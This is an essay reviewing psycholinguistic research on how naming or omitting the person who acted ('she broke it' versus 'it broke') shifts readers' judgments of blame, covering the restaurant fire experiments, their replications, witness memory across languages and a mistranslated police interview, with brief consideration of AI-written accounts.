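# How AI-generated wording of events shifts human judgments of blame

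## How a sentence names or omits the person who acted

When describing most accidents in English, a writer can either name the person who acted ("she toppled the candle") or leave her out ("the candle toppled"). In some experiments, readers blamed a person more when the sentence made her the doer. AI systems now write many of the accounts that people read, including news summaries, drafts of police reports and explanations of the systems' own mistakes. If a handful of AI models share a tendency to name or omit the doer, that tendency could affect a great many judgments about who was at fault.

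### Six reports of a broken window

Suppose a house painter named Dana carries a ladder across a neighbor's yard, turns around, and puts one end through a window. A witness could report this in at least six ways. Linguists use the term *agent* for the person or thing that a sentence presents as doing the action.

| Construction | Sentence | What a reader can recover about the doer |
|---|---|---|
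| Active | Dana broke the window. | Dana did it. |
| Passive with a named agent | The window was broken by Dana. | Dana did it. |
| Agentless passive | The window was broken. | Someone or something did it. |
| Intransitive | The window broke. | Nothing. There may have been no doer. |
| Nominalization | The window breakage happened at noon. | Nothing, unless the writer adds a name. |
| Active with a tool as subject | The ladder broke the window. | A ladder did it, and somebody was probably holding it. |

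A passive sentence can imply that someone acted without naming them. Mauner and Koenig (1999), in *Lexical encoding of event participant information*, give the example "The ship was sunk," which people typically take to mean that someone sank it. "The ship sank" doesn't suggest this. Mauner, Tanenhaus and Carlson (1995), in *Implicit Arguments in Sentence Processing*, had tested for this unstated agent by adding a phrase of purpose, since a purpose needs someone to have it. "The wheel was spun to win a prize" reads naturally because it implies that somebody spun the wheel and wanted the prize. "The wheel spun to win a prize" reads oddly because it implies no such person. They argued that the unstated agent comes from the form of the verb. Reading times and eye movements in the 1999 experiments supported this, indicating that readers had this information as soon as they recognized the verb.

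A reader can notice that an agentless passive, such as "The window was broken," leaves out who acted, and would naturally ask "Who broke it?" After "The window broke," the reader would more likely ask "How?"

Some intransitive sentences imply a doer without naming one. *Linguistic vs. Conceptual Sources of Implicit Agents in Sentence Comprehension* (Mauner and Koenig, 2000) examined verbs such as "sell." "The house sold" mentions no seller, but a sale requires one. Readers asked to spot contradictions about the doer did so as accurately after such sentences as after passives. Readers' inferences about the doer depend on their knowledge of the world as well as on the grammar.

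A nominalization turns the action into a noun, which needs no subject. The writer can still name the person who acted, as in "Dana's breaking of the window", or leave them out. A reader of the phrase "officer-involved shooting" learns that an officer was involved but not who fired.

The ladder sentence has an agent, so nothing seems to be missing, and a reader has to know something about ladders to look for Dana. This is easy with a ladder but less easy with "The chatbot made an error," where a reader could reasonably stop at the chatbot or look further to the people who built it, sold it or relied on it.

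### Passive voice and agent omission

The passive sometimes hides who acted, as writing teachers often warn, but it doesn't have to. Language Log's *The passive in English* gives the standard account, in which the subject of an ordinary clause with an action verb is normally the agent, and a passive clause switches the roles. "The window was broken by Dana" makes the window the subject and still names Dana.

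Zwicky (2009), in *Be-less passives and be-ful non-passives*, noted that many people call any clause passive if it is "vague on agency," whatever its grammar. Pullum (2010), in *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive*, collected many published complaints about the passive from critics who could not tell passives from actives.

*Agent omission* is any wording that leaves out who acted, whether by agentless passive ("the window was broken"), intransitive verb ("the window broke") or nominalization ("the breaking of the window"). Studies of machine-written text risk counting only passives, because a computer can find those more easily than a missing agent. A search for passives would flag "the window was broken by Dana," which names her, and miss "the window broke," which is in the active voice but names no one responsible.

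In a footnote to their experiments on blame, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010, *How much for a transitive?*) made a similar distinction between two kinds of description, both in the active voice. An *agentive description* makes the doer the subject of a transitive verb ("Dana broke the window"), while a *non-agentive description* states the event without naming a doer ("the window broke").

### Cause, responsibility, blame and punishment

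A reader who knows that Dana broke the window still has to decide whether to blame her. Shaver (1985), in *The Attribution of Causality*, split that decision into three questions: what caused the event, whether anyone is responsible for it, and who is to blame. Blame requires that the cause include something a human being did. Weiner (1995), in *Judgments of Responsibility*, examined how the answers contribute to emotions such as anger. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Weiner's scheme as a sequence in which an observer asks whether a person or the situation produced the outcome, then whether the person could have controlled it, then whether there were mitigating circumstances.

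Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the most detailed sequence. The observer notices that something bad has happened, asks whether an agent caused it and, if so, asks whether the agent meant to. Blame for an intentional act depends on how good the agent's reasons were, while blame for an unintentional one depends on whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and could have. Malle and colleagues avoid the word "responsibility," calling it "a hopelessly equivocal concept," because researchers had used it for causation, duty, intention and blame itself. The word is still useful in a narrow sense, to mean being accountable for an outcome before anyone has considered excuses or justifications.

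Changing the details of Dana's example can separate all four. If the ground gives way under her foot and the ladder swings into the window, she caused the damage but is hardly responsible, because she could not have foreseen or prevented it. If a child runs out and Dana deliberately swings the ladder into the window to avoid hitting the child, she is responsible, because she knew what she was doing and chose it, but most people would not blame her. If the town fines any contractor whose crew damages a neighbor's house, whatever the reason, Dana's employer has to pay even though he or she was across town, broke nothing and did nothing wrong. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) mentions a similar case in real law, strict liability, under which the manager of a food plant can be held liable for tainted meat despite having followed every safety precaution.

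People do distinguish responsibility from blame when asked. Yu and colleagues had two experts in social psychology rate the two separately for characters in controlled scenarios, and kept the ratings on which both agreed. The experts assigned no responsibility in about 8 percent of the responsibility questions and no blame in about 25 percent of the blame questions. The 32 language models that Yu and colleagues tested were worse at this. The best model matched the experts' exact rating on a four-step scale 58 percent of the time, and most models did better on responsibility than on blame.

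Experiments on wording often measure financial liability, the amount that participants think a person should pay. Researchers use it as a proxy for punishment, but many people think that whoever breaks a window should pay for it, even if they weren't at fault. An effect on liability is therefore weaker evidence about blame than an effect on blame ratings.

The sequence in *A Theory of Blame* also suggests where wording might affect blame. When the laboratory of Malle and two coauthors gave people a bare description of a bad event and let them ask questions, people mostly asked first whether some agent had caused it. A report that omits the agent leaves that question open, and without an agent there is no one to blame. The choice of verb can also settle later questions, as in "He forgot his wife's birthday," where "forgot" indicates that the lapse was unintentional.

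In Alicke's account, people react to an event with a flash of feeling, then weigh the evidence about control and intention in a way that favors blaming whoever provoked that feeling. A vivid verb could then raise blame without settling any factual question. Malle and colleagues think the evidence for this distortion is weak. An experiment that records only a final blame rating cannot distinguish between the two views.

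### Lost information or changed presentation

Wording could change a judgment in two ways. First, a report may leave out a fact. Someone who reads only "The window was broken" cannot blame Dana, because they have never heard of her. Second, a report may include every fact but present them so that the reader pictures the event differently. For example, a paragraph might say that Dana was carrying a ladder through the yard and turned around, then end with either "she broke the window" or "the window broke." Almost every reader of either version would know that Dana was holding the ladder.

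*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea of a situation model, the mental representation of an event that a reader builds from a text, to explain how wording changes the reader's picture of the event. An agentive sentence, which names the person who acted, may make that person more prominent in the model, which the reader then uses to remember and reason about the event.

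An experimenter can separate these two explanations by making sure all participants know who acted, either by naming the person in both versions and keeping the nouns, verbs and adjectives the same, or by showing the event on video. If the difference in blame disappears, readers of the non-agentive version had only lacked information. If it persists, the wording itself must have an effect. Fausey and Boroditsky used both controls. They named the same woman and matched the words in two accounts of a restaurant fire, and they showed some participants footage of a televised mishap.

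If a report omits the name of the person who acted, an editor can add it. It is much less obvious what to do when a report names the person but still leaves a milder impression of what they did, because the editor has to choose some sentence structure.

Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge, crediting the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, that two versions with the same stated facts may still convey different things, because readers assume the writer had a reason for choosing one form over the other. That choice may be a decent clue to what happened. Among the 197,745 trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, cases with "broke it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict 76 percent of the time, against 70 percent for "it broke." For "burned it" and "it burned," the figures were 77 and 57 percent. The wording may have influenced the verdicts, or people may have been readier to say "he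 burned it" of defendants who had in fact burned it. The correlation is consistent with both. If the second explanation is right, it is sensible for a reader to take "it broke" as a hint of innocence.

AI-written text could mislead readers who sensibly treat the omission of a person as a clue about blame. A witness who says "the window broke" instead of "Dana broke the window" may have a reason not to accuse Dana, but a language model may produce the same words because of a stylistic tendency unrelated to the evidence.

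The effects of grammar can also be overestimated. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study conducted just before the 2008 US election, in which some Californians answered survey questions about being "a voter" and others about whether "to vote." Turnout was 95.5 percent in the noun group and 81.8 percent in the verb group, but other researchers later failed to replicate the result. Large effects of subtle wording on real behavior seem to be especially hard to reproduce.

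### Three questions about AI-written accounts

Three questions about such accounts are easy to confuse: which wordings AI systems produce, whether those wordings change readers' judgments, and whether a given wording is faithful to the *source text*, meaning the record, transcript or report from which the AI system writes. Counting constructions in a model's output answers only the first question. The second requires an experiment on people, and the third requires a comparison with the source.

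Suppose a model summarizes a statement from a neighbor who heard glass shatter and found the pane in pieces with nobody around. "The window broke" is a faithful summary, and "Someone broke the window" goes beyond the evidence. If the model instead receives Dana's admission that she hit the window with her ladder, "The window broke" is still true, but it omits her role even though she admitted it. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell which statement the model received.

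## The restaurant fire experiments and their replications

Most of the evidence that agentive wording raises blame comes from one short story in which a napkin catches fire in a restaurant. Fausey and Boroditsky wrote two versions of it and used them in two of their three studies. Other researchers have since reproduced the result in English, but the effect is much weaker in Croatian, and few people have tried the same test on other accidents.

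### Mrs. Smith's napkin

In the story, Mrs. Smith stands up to leave after dinner with friends, and her napkin lands on the candle in the middle of the table. The fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet before the staff put it out, and nobody gets hurt. The two versions of the story differ in how they use six verbs.

| Agentive version | Non-agentive version |
|---|---|
| She flopped her napkin on the candle. | Her napkin flopped on the candle. |
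| She had ignited the napkin. | The napkin had ignited. |
| She toppled the candle and ignited the tablecloth. | The candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. |
| She overturned the table and ignited the carpet. | The table overturned and the carpet ignited. |

In both versions, Mrs. Smith reaches for the napkin and then jumps back from the table, so readers of either can work out that her movements spread the fire.

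In Study 1, 236 Stanford students read one of the two versions in a packet of unrelated surveys and rated how much Mrs. Smith was to blame, from 1 to 7. The agentive group averaged 4.83 and the non-agentive group 4.01. The students also learned that the fire had cost the restaurant $1,500, which its insurance didn't cover, and said how much of this Mrs. Smith should pay. The agentive group's average was $935, 36 percent more than the non-agentive group's $689.

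Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here *d* was 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for payment. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the agentive version would blame Mrs. Smith more than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 65 percent of the time. That is a large effect for changing a few verbs, but many people who read "the napkin had ignited" still blamed her more than some people who read "she had ignited the napkin."

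Two years earlier, a California judge had rejected petitioners' objection to the title of a 2008 ballot measure, "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry," ruling that "there is nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs." Study 1 makes that general statement hard to defend, though it doesn't show that the judge decided the case wrongly, because a ballot title isn't an accident report.

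Both versions of the story are in the active voice, so the experiments did not test how readers respond to a passive such as "the napkin was ignited."

### Payment after a panel has assigned the blame

The students in Study 1 may have charged Mrs. Smith more only because they blamed her more. To test whether wording could affect the payment in some other way, Fausey and Boroditsky gave 179 more students the same story along with a blame rating from an independent review panel. The rating was 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8, depending on the survey. The students decided only how much Mrs. Smith should pay.

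Readers asked for more money when the panel's rating was higher, with an average of $426 for a low rating, $615 for a middle one and $974 for a high one. The wording still made a difference. Readers of the agentive version asked for $731 on average, and readers of the non-agentive version asked for $578. This gap of $153 is a little smaller than the one between a low and a middle rating. Fausey and Boroditsky found no sign that the effect of wording depended on the panel's rating.

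They conclude that wording can affect a penalty directly, as well as through the verdict. In a court that decides guilt first and the penalty afterward, the description of the event could therefore influence both decisions. The study shows only that an official finding about blame doesn't cancel the effect of the wording, which is a slightly weaker claim. Nobody asked the students for their own view of the blame, and that view could still have influenced the payment. A student who hears that a panel chose 4 may privately think that 6 is fairer, and the agentive version may have made that more likely.

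### A mishap that people could watch

Study 3 replaced the fire with a real event. At the end of the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, Justin Timberlake reached across Janet Jackson and part of her costume came off, exposing her breast on national television. Timberlake's apology called it a "wardrobe malfunction," a nominalization that mentions neither performer. Nearly all of the 589 online participants had heard of the incident, and two thirds had already seen the video.

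In the agentive version, Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice" and then "slid the cover right off Jackson's chest." In the other version, "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore," and "the cover slid right off." Some participants only read about the incident, while others also watched the last six seconds of the performance before or after reading.

Participants divided 100 percent of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake's share averaged 39 percent after the agentive version and 30 percent after the non-agentive one. Chance received 34 and 43 percent respectively, so almost all of Timberlake's additional blame under the agentive wording came from chance. Jackson's share hardly changed, which makes sense because both versions described her actions in the same words.

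The results for fines are less clear. The Federal Communications Commission had tried to fine the broadcaster, CBS, $550,000, and participants said how much each party should have paid. The question mentioned that a court had dismissed the fine, and more than half of the participants fined Timberlake nothing. The agentive group fined him $88,818 on average, 53 percent more than the other group's $57,989. Part of the gap arose because more people in the agentive group fined him at all, 47 percent against 38 percent. Among those who did, the agentive group's fines were about 26 percent higher.

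Watching the video didn't measurably weaken the effect, even for people who saw it just before they read. This is the best evidence in the paper that wording does more than supply missing facts, since these participants had seen whose hand it was. However, six seconds of video can't establish whether Timberlake meant to do it. "Tore part of the bodice" sounds more deliberate than "part of the bodice tore," and participants may have used the wording to judge his intent. There were also only around 100 people for each combination of wording and viewing, so a modest weakening could have gone unnoticed.

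### The same fire in English and Croatian

Twelve years later, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated both restaurant studies with the original materials in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*. They committed to their methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward. They recruited native English speakers living in the United States and gave a Croatian translation to Croatian students.

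The English results closely matched the originals. Posavec (2023) reports the effect sizes in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a University of Zagreb master's thesis on the role of agentive wording in blame for accidents.

| Measure | Original, Stanford students | Replication, US adults | Replication, Croatian students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame (Study 1) | *d* = 0.53 | *d* = 0.58 | *d* = 0.18 |
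| Payment (Study 1) | *d* = 0.52 | *d* = 0.47 | No effect found |
| Payment with panel rating (Study 2) | 3% of variation | 4% of variation | No effect found |

The bottom row shows the share of the variation in people's answers that the wording accounts for. Posavec reports 532 participants in the replication's analysis but doesn't break that number down by experiment or language.

A third group, Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), also found the effect in English. They reported in a conference poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, that wording affected undergraduates' judgments of both blame and liability. The race of the person who caused the accident also affected these judgments, but the effect of wording didn't depend on it. The effect of wording therefore looks solid for this story in English.

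*Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists the 2022 outcome as "mixed." The label is fair, but it could suggest that the English results were shaky, when all of the problems were in the Croatian results.

Tonković and colleagues also asked how active a part Mrs. Smith played in the fire, to check that readers had noticed the difference in wording. English readers noticed it in both experiments. Croatian readers noticed it in the first but not in the second, so the missing effect on payment there is hard to interpret. The difference may be easier to overlook in Croatian, because the main verb has the same form in "she ignited the napkin" (*zapalila je salvetu*) and "the napkin ignited" (*zapalila se salveta*).

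Tonković and colleagues suggest another explanation, which depends on how speakers of a language normally describe accidents. English speakers usually use agentive descriptions, so "the napkin ignited" is an unusual choice and may seem to excuse Mrs. Smith. In a language where people normally describe accidents without a doer, that sentence would not excuse her, and "she ignited the napkin" would be the unusual choice. That wording might raise blame, but perhaps not by much, because people start out fairly lenient about accidents. The idea is reasonable, and there is evidence that Spanish and Japanese speakers use fewer agentive descriptions for accidents than English speakers do, but nobody has collected the data for Croatian.

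They also considered the more mundane possibility that Croatian students have little experience of restaurants with candles on the table, or think that a guest shouldn't have to pay for an accident even when the guest is to blame. Changing the story would test this.

### Thirteen other accidents

Posavec wrote 13 new stories in Croatian. In these, a courier loses an architect's plans in a storm, a woman falls asleep while running a bath and floods her neighbor's ceiling, and a beginner loses control of a drone and hits a cyclist, among other accidents. Each story had an agentive and a non-agentive version, which differed in two to six verbs. The 462 participants, aged 18 to 30, read one randomly chosen version of every story. They rated blame from 1 to 7 and then set a punishment, which was money in some stories and something else in others, such as a number of free deliveries.

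| Story | Blame, agentive | Blame, non-agentive | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5.40 | 4.83 | 0.31 |
| Seminar | 4.46 | 4.03 | 0.21 |
| Dress | 5.04 | 4.68 | 0.20 |
| Delivery | 5.56 | 5.26 | 0.18 |
| Bicycle | 3.27 | 3.06 | 0.12 |
| Stamps | 5.18 | 5.06 | 0.07 |
| Loudspeaker | 4.48 | 4.41 | 0.04 |
| Bathroom | 5.66 | 5.65 | 0.01 |
| Figurine | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0.00 |
| Glass | 3.11 | 3.21 | −0.06 |
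| Freezer | 4.39 | 4.51 | −0.07 |
| Books | 2.63 | 2.77 | −0.08 |
| Cake | 4.63 | 4.84 | −0.12 |

Only the top four differences were statistically significant, and only the drone story passed the stricter threshold Posavec calculated to account for 26 tests. On the looser threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result among 13 on average, so the four are probably not all due to chance. But the typical effect is tiny. Posavec didn't pool the stories because they differ in so many ways, but a simple average of the 13 effects is about 0.06, roughly a tenth of the effect in English.

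Wording had no significant effect on punishment in any story, but some of the punishment questions were very unlikely to detect one. In the bathroom story, the repair cost 400 euros, and at least half of the readers of each version said the woman should pay exactly that amount. Other questions gave no reference figure, and the answers varied widely. The null result on punishment is therefore weaker evidence than the results on blame.

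Posavec found little that separates the four stories at the top from the rest. The number of altered verbs doesn't explain the difference, because the freezer story had six, as many as the restaurant fire, and showed no effect. The victim's identity doesn't explain it either, because the victim is a stranger in the drone story, a relative in the dress story and the person responsible in the seminar story. Average blame doesn't fully separate the two groups, though all four effects appeared in stories with average blame of at least 4.

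Posavec offers a guess about the drone. In the agentive version, the man crashes the drone into the bicycle and knocks the cyclist over. In the non-agentive version, the drone heads for the cyclist and crashes into the bicycle, and the cyclist falls. The second version replaces the man as the doer with another moving thing, much as "the ladder broke the window" does with Dana's ladder. If the guess is right, making a machine the subject could take more blame off its operator than naming no doer at all. The guess came after the results and rests on one story, so it needs its own experiment.

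The study may understate the effect. Everyone answered the same two questions 13 times, and most people probably realized by the second story that the research was about blame. Posavec had also advertised it on social media as a study of blame and punishment for accidents. Readers who know that a study is about blame may think harder about the facts and pay less attention to the verbs. Participants weren't paid, and more than a third of those who opened the survey didn't finish it. Posavec tried to allow for the repetition by showing everyone the freezer story first. That should have made it the closest match to the original experiments, but it showed no effect.

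### One language or one story?

The English evidence comes mainly from one fictional fire and one televised mishap, while the Croatian evidence covers 14 accidents, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the language and how much to the stories. Language, or something that goes with it, must account for part of the difference, because the same fire produced a much smaller effect in Croatian. Something about the fire may account for another part. Posavec recommends giving all 13 stories to English speakers, which would be cheap and would resolve much of the uncertainty.

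In a smaller English-language experiment with a different story, Langston, Tillman and Louwerse (2013), in *Attribution of responsibility by Spanish and English speakers*, asked 85 people in the Nashville area to read about a shop owner who sues a customer over a broken vase. The four wordings were that the customer broke the vase, the vase was broken by him, the vase was broken, or the vase broke. The wording had no significant overall effect on how responsible people thought the customer was.

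This study should not be counted for or against the effect. It would be useful evidence against a general effect, and about passives, if it had been larger. Half of the participants read the story in Spanish, which left about 10 people for each wording in each language. Groups that small would usually fail to show a real effect as large as the one in the restaurant fire experiments. The statistics in the paper also fit about 120 participants better than 85.

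Posavec also describes two experiments that were not about accidents. Birk and Kausel (2016) had people read about a manager whose error led to an unfair distribution of bonuses. Those who read an agentive description thought the manager had acted more unfairly and were more likely to say they would complain. Wang and McGlone (2019) found that readers of an agentive apology saw the act as less harmful and less intentional, and thought the speaker showed more regret. So "I broke it" and "she broke it" can have opposite effects on how people see the person who broke it, presumably because the first is also an admission.

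Other changes in grammar may not affect blame. *The blame game: An investigation of grammatical aspect and blame judgments* compared "Mark was punching John" with "Mark punched John" in five experiments and found no difference in blame. However, people blamed an agent more for actions described first in the account than for actions described last.

Agentive wording will probably raise blame for a new accident described in English, but by less than it did for Mrs. Smith. The Super Bowl study, by the same researchers, found a smaller effect on blame, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Figures such as "36 percent more in damages" are specific to the restaurant fire and aren't reliable estimates for other cases.

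### When the judgment comes first

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the wording and the participants judged the event. Outside the laboratory, the person describing an event has usually already formed an opinion of it, which can affect their choice of words.

Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023), in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, let participants choose their own words. People watched an event in which someone caused damage on purpose, caused it by accident or was only a bystander. They then described it, said whether it was intentional and decided how much the person should pay. Those who thought it was intentional used more agentive descriptions, and those who used agentive descriptions assigned higher payments. Both findings could be true even if the words influenced no one, because a viewer who believes that a man smashed something deliberately will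 tend both to say "he smashed it" and to make him pay.

The same problem affects the Old Bailey records. In killing trials, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 65 percent of cases where the record said "killed" and 56 percent where it said "died." If the cause of death was in doubt, a careful witness would say "she died," and a careful jury might acquit. Testing whether the verb itself made a difference would require giving the same evidence to different juries in the two wordings. Study 1 is a small version of that experiment, but with an imaginary fire and no one facing prison.

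Arguments on the internet provide a much larger modern record. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) collected 22,795 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users vote on the answers, and the most popular answer decides the verdict. Software labeled who was doing what in each clause. When the software found an agent, posters judged to be in the wrong had made themselves the agent 50.2 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent for posters judged to be in the right.

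This is in the same direction as the laboratory results, but a difference of two percentage points is very small, and with so many sentences even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The measure is also much broader than the contrast in the restaurant story, since it counts the author as an agent in clauses like "I don't want my fiancé to take care of them." Adding these features to post length barely improved Zhou and colleagues' predictions of verdicts. A later study, *The blame game: Understanding blame assignment in social media* (2023), also found that authors who presented themselves as suffering harm tended to receive less blame.

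Zhou and colleagues found that the author was the subject of 37 percent of the passives in posts by blamed authors and 46 percent in posts by the others. They had expected blamed authors to use more passives about themselves, because earlier experiments had suggested that making a victim the subject of a passive sentence makes the victim seem more responsible. The difference may be because people who have been treated badly have more to write about what others did to them, as in one of the study's examples, "I was removed from the bridal party."

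Zhou and colleagues also point out that the people who write the posts may know, or suspect, that they behaved badly. Someone who feels guilty might write "I ruined her dinner" where someone who feels less guilty would write "the dinner was ruined," and the commenters could be responding to that self-blame as much as to the events. Others may avoid naming themselves as the cause to look innocent. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by rewriting the same posts in both styles and showing each version to different readers.

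## Witness memory and translated testimony

A court often learns about an accident from a witness, who has to remember who was involved before anyone can assign blame. Speakers of different languages tend to describe accidents differently, and in several experiments their memories differed too. English speakers were better at remembering who had acted, and Spanish speakers at remembering whether the person had meant to. A translator can lose either kind of information. In one California case, an interpreter seems to have translated a suspect's claim of an accident as an admission.

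### Who broke the pencil?

Fausey and Boroditsky, who ran the restaurant fire experiments, worked with two colleagues to compare English speakers in the United States with Japanese speakers in Japan. They filmed two versions of each of 16 small events, such as a pencil breaking. In the intentional version, a man picks up the pencil, snaps it and looks satisfied. In the accidental version, the pencil breaks while he is writing and he throws up his hands in surprise. A man in a black shirt acted out half of the events, and a man in a white shirt did the rest.

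In the first experiment, 58 English speakers and 22 Japanese speakers watched the videos and typed an answer to "What happened?" Both groups nearly always used agentive descriptions for intentional events, but the Japanese speakers used them less often than the English speakers for accidents. Non-agentive descriptions are easy to form in Japanese because many verbs come in pairs, such as *waru* (to break something) and *wareru* (to break). Posavec notes that Okuno and colleagues later confirmed this difference in descriptions.

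A separate group of 62 students at Stanford and 70 in Tokyo, who never described the events, took the memory test. They watched the silent videos knowing that a memory test would follow, but not what they would be asked. They then saw a third man perform each event, followed by photographs of the original two men, and had to answer "Who did it the first time?" Guessing would give a score of about 50 percent.

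| Measure | English speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Agentive descriptions, intentional events | 97% | 97% |
| Agentive descriptions, accidents | 69% | 52% |
| Correct man remembered, intentional events | 72% | 70% |
| Correct man remembered, accidents | 73% | 66% |

The seven-point gap for accidents amounts to about half an event out of the eight accidents each person saw. The Japanese students did about as well as the Americans on intentional events, so a generally worse memory doesn't explain the gap. But the statistical evidence is modest. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the gap would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. They also excluded eight people whose scores for intentional and accidental events differed by an unusual amount. This is a common precaution, but the study was about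 that difference.

Fausey and Boroditsky found the same pattern when they compared English and Spanish speakers. *Between Two Grammatical Gender Systems*, a study of memory in Ukrainian–Russian bilinguals, describes one of their events, in which a person pops a balloon with a tack, either on purpose or by accident while reaching to put the tack in a container. The two groups remembered the people behind intentional events equally well. For accidents, English speakers used more agentive descriptions and better remembered who was involved. This makes it harder to attribute the Japanese result to something specific to Japan.

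In *Conceptualisation of event roles in L1 and L2 by Japanese learners*, however, English speakers remembered human agents less accurately than Japanese speakers did, although the researchers had expected no difference. That study also used scenes in which animals or disasters affected people, so it wasn't a repeat of the earlier experiment, but it still counts against any simple rule that English speakers remember agents better. *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension* reports that Spanish and Basque speakers both recognized agents faster and more accurately than the people or things acted on, while the differences between the two languages varied from task to task. People seem to pay attention to agents whatever language they speak, and any effect of language on this is probably small.

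### Sentences about burned toast

Comparing speakers of different languages can't show that language causes the difference in memory, because Japanese and American students differ in much more than language. For example, people in Japan may consider it polite to look away when someone has an embarrassing accident. This would explain the poorer memory for accidents, and perhaps also the habit of describing them without an agent. The Spanish comparison helps only a little, since Spanish and English speakers also grow up with different customs.

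Fausey and her colleagues therefore ran another experiment with English speakers only. The 65 participants listened to 24 sentences and clicked on the picture that matched each one. One group heard only agentive sentences, such as "He burned the toast," and the other only non-agentive ones, such as "The toast burned." The correct picture was the same for both groups. All the participants then watched videos of intentional and accidental events and took the same kind of memory test. None of the sentences used a verb that could describe anything in the videos.

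The agentive group picked the right man 78 percent of the time, and the non-agentive group 71 percent. Before hearing the sentences, everyone had taken a memory test on which way objects were facing. The non-agentive group scored slightly higher on it, so a generally poorer memory doesn't explain the result.

This experiment tests causation more directly because the researchers chose which sentences each person heard. They could not have assigned people a native language, and speakers of different languages also differ in upbringing. Here, both groups spoke English, and the planned difference between them was what they heard during a few minutes of listening.

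The result still needs a larger replication. Only 60 people remained after exclusions, and the researchers again used a one-tailed test. On a two-tailed test, a difference this large would arise about 9 percent of the time if the sentences had no effect. The researchers also found no sign that the sentences affected memory for accidents more than for intentional events, whereas the difference between languages appeared only for accidents. So the experiment supports the idea that wording can direct attention toward or away from people, but it doesn't establish that a lifetime of speaking Japanese has this effect.

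The sentences about toast had nothing to do with the events that people later forgot. If the result holds up, someone who reads many AI-written accounts that omit the agent might therefore pay slightly less attention to who acted in the next event they see. Ordinary reading mixes constructions, so any such effect would probably be weaker than in an experiment where people heard only one kind.

### Remembering whether it was an accident

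English speakers are not necessarily better witnesses, because a witness may also have to say whether an act was deliberate, and Spanish speakers have an advantage there.

In *From the Crime Scene to the Language Lab and Back*, Filipović (2022) explains the grammar using sentences about a broken glass. *Ariel rompió el vaso* has the same structure as "Ariel broke the glass," but Spanish speakers generally use it when Ariel meant to break it. For an accident, they would normally say *Se le rompió el vaso a Ariel*, literally something like "The glass broke to Ariel," which mentions Ariel as the person the accident happened to. They can also say *El vaso se rompió* ("The glass broke"), which doesn't mention Ariel at all.

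English speakers can say "Ariel broke the glass" in both cases. They could add "by accident," but they often don't bother.

Filipović (2013), in *Constructing causation in language and memory*, tested whether this difference affects what people remember. English and Spanish speakers watched clips of deliberate acts, such as a girl pushing a Barbie doll off a bed, and of accidents, such as a woman knocking a water bottle off a desk while looking for something. They described each clip, and when later asked to recall whether the act was intentional, the Spanish speakers did better.

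In a later experiment, Filipović tested students in their second language. Spanish students speaking English gave a wrong answer, or none, for 14 percent of the accidents, compared with 39 percent for English students speaking Spanish. Their first-language habits apparently mattered more than the language they were speaking. The English students had learned forms such as *se cayó* ("it fell"), but they also used them for deliberate acts. A police officer who learned Spanish as an adult might make the same mistake, or fail to notice when a suspect uses such a form to say that something was an accident.

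Filipović's participants described each clip before the memory test, while Fausey's described nothing. A Spanish speaker who has just said *Se le cayó la botella* ("She dropped the bottle by accident") has in effect answered the later memory question, and may be remembering the sentence more than the event. The advantage could therefore be smaller for a witness who hasn't told anyone what happened.

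Both kinds of memory matter for blame, but neither research team tested both in the same people, so this evidence doesn't support ranking the two languages. It does show why counting agents is a poor measure of how informative a description is. "The glass broke" omits Ariel, while *Se le rompió el vaso a Ariel* includes Ariel and makes clear that the breaking was an accident.

### How an accident became an admission

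Filipović (2021), in *Confession to Make*, examined 50 police interviews from the United Kingdom and 50 interrogations from California. The transcripts contained 17 confessions or admissions of guilt. Filipović judged 11 of them inadvertent, meaning that the suspect did not realize what they were confessing to, or that the police inferred an admission the suspect had not clearly made. One of the 11 depended on the Spanish construction for accidents.

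The suspect, who spoke only Spanish, had carried a woman down some stairs, and she later died. One of his relatives interpreted for the police at the scene. An officer asked what he then did with her, but the interpreter translated the question as "And what happened?" The man answered *se me cayó*, meaning that she fell from his hold by accident. The interpreter translated this as "I dropped her on the steps." When the officer asked where he had dropped her, the interpreter used the verb *botaste*, so the man heard "Where did you throw her?" He answered "Here" and showed them the place.

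Filipović considers "I dropped her" a legitimate translation, because English has no close equivalent of *se me cayó* and people do say "drop" about accidents. But the officer had no way of knowing that the Spanish ruled out intent. *Botaste* was a worse error, because it put an accusation into the question. By answering "Here," the man appeared to accept that he had thrown her. Because of the change to the officer's opening question, the man was explaining what had happened, while the officer thought the man was explaining what he had done.

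According to Filipović, the man was describing an unintentional killing, but the police took the translation as a confession to murder, in a state that had the death penalty. None of the officers or interpreters who interviewed him later showed any awareness that he had denied intent. The records were anonymous, so Filipović could not find out how the case ended or whether the translation affected the outcome. The phrase *se me cayó* does not prove that it was an accident, since a man who had thrown her might say the same thing. A better translation would have let the police hear his claim and question him about it.

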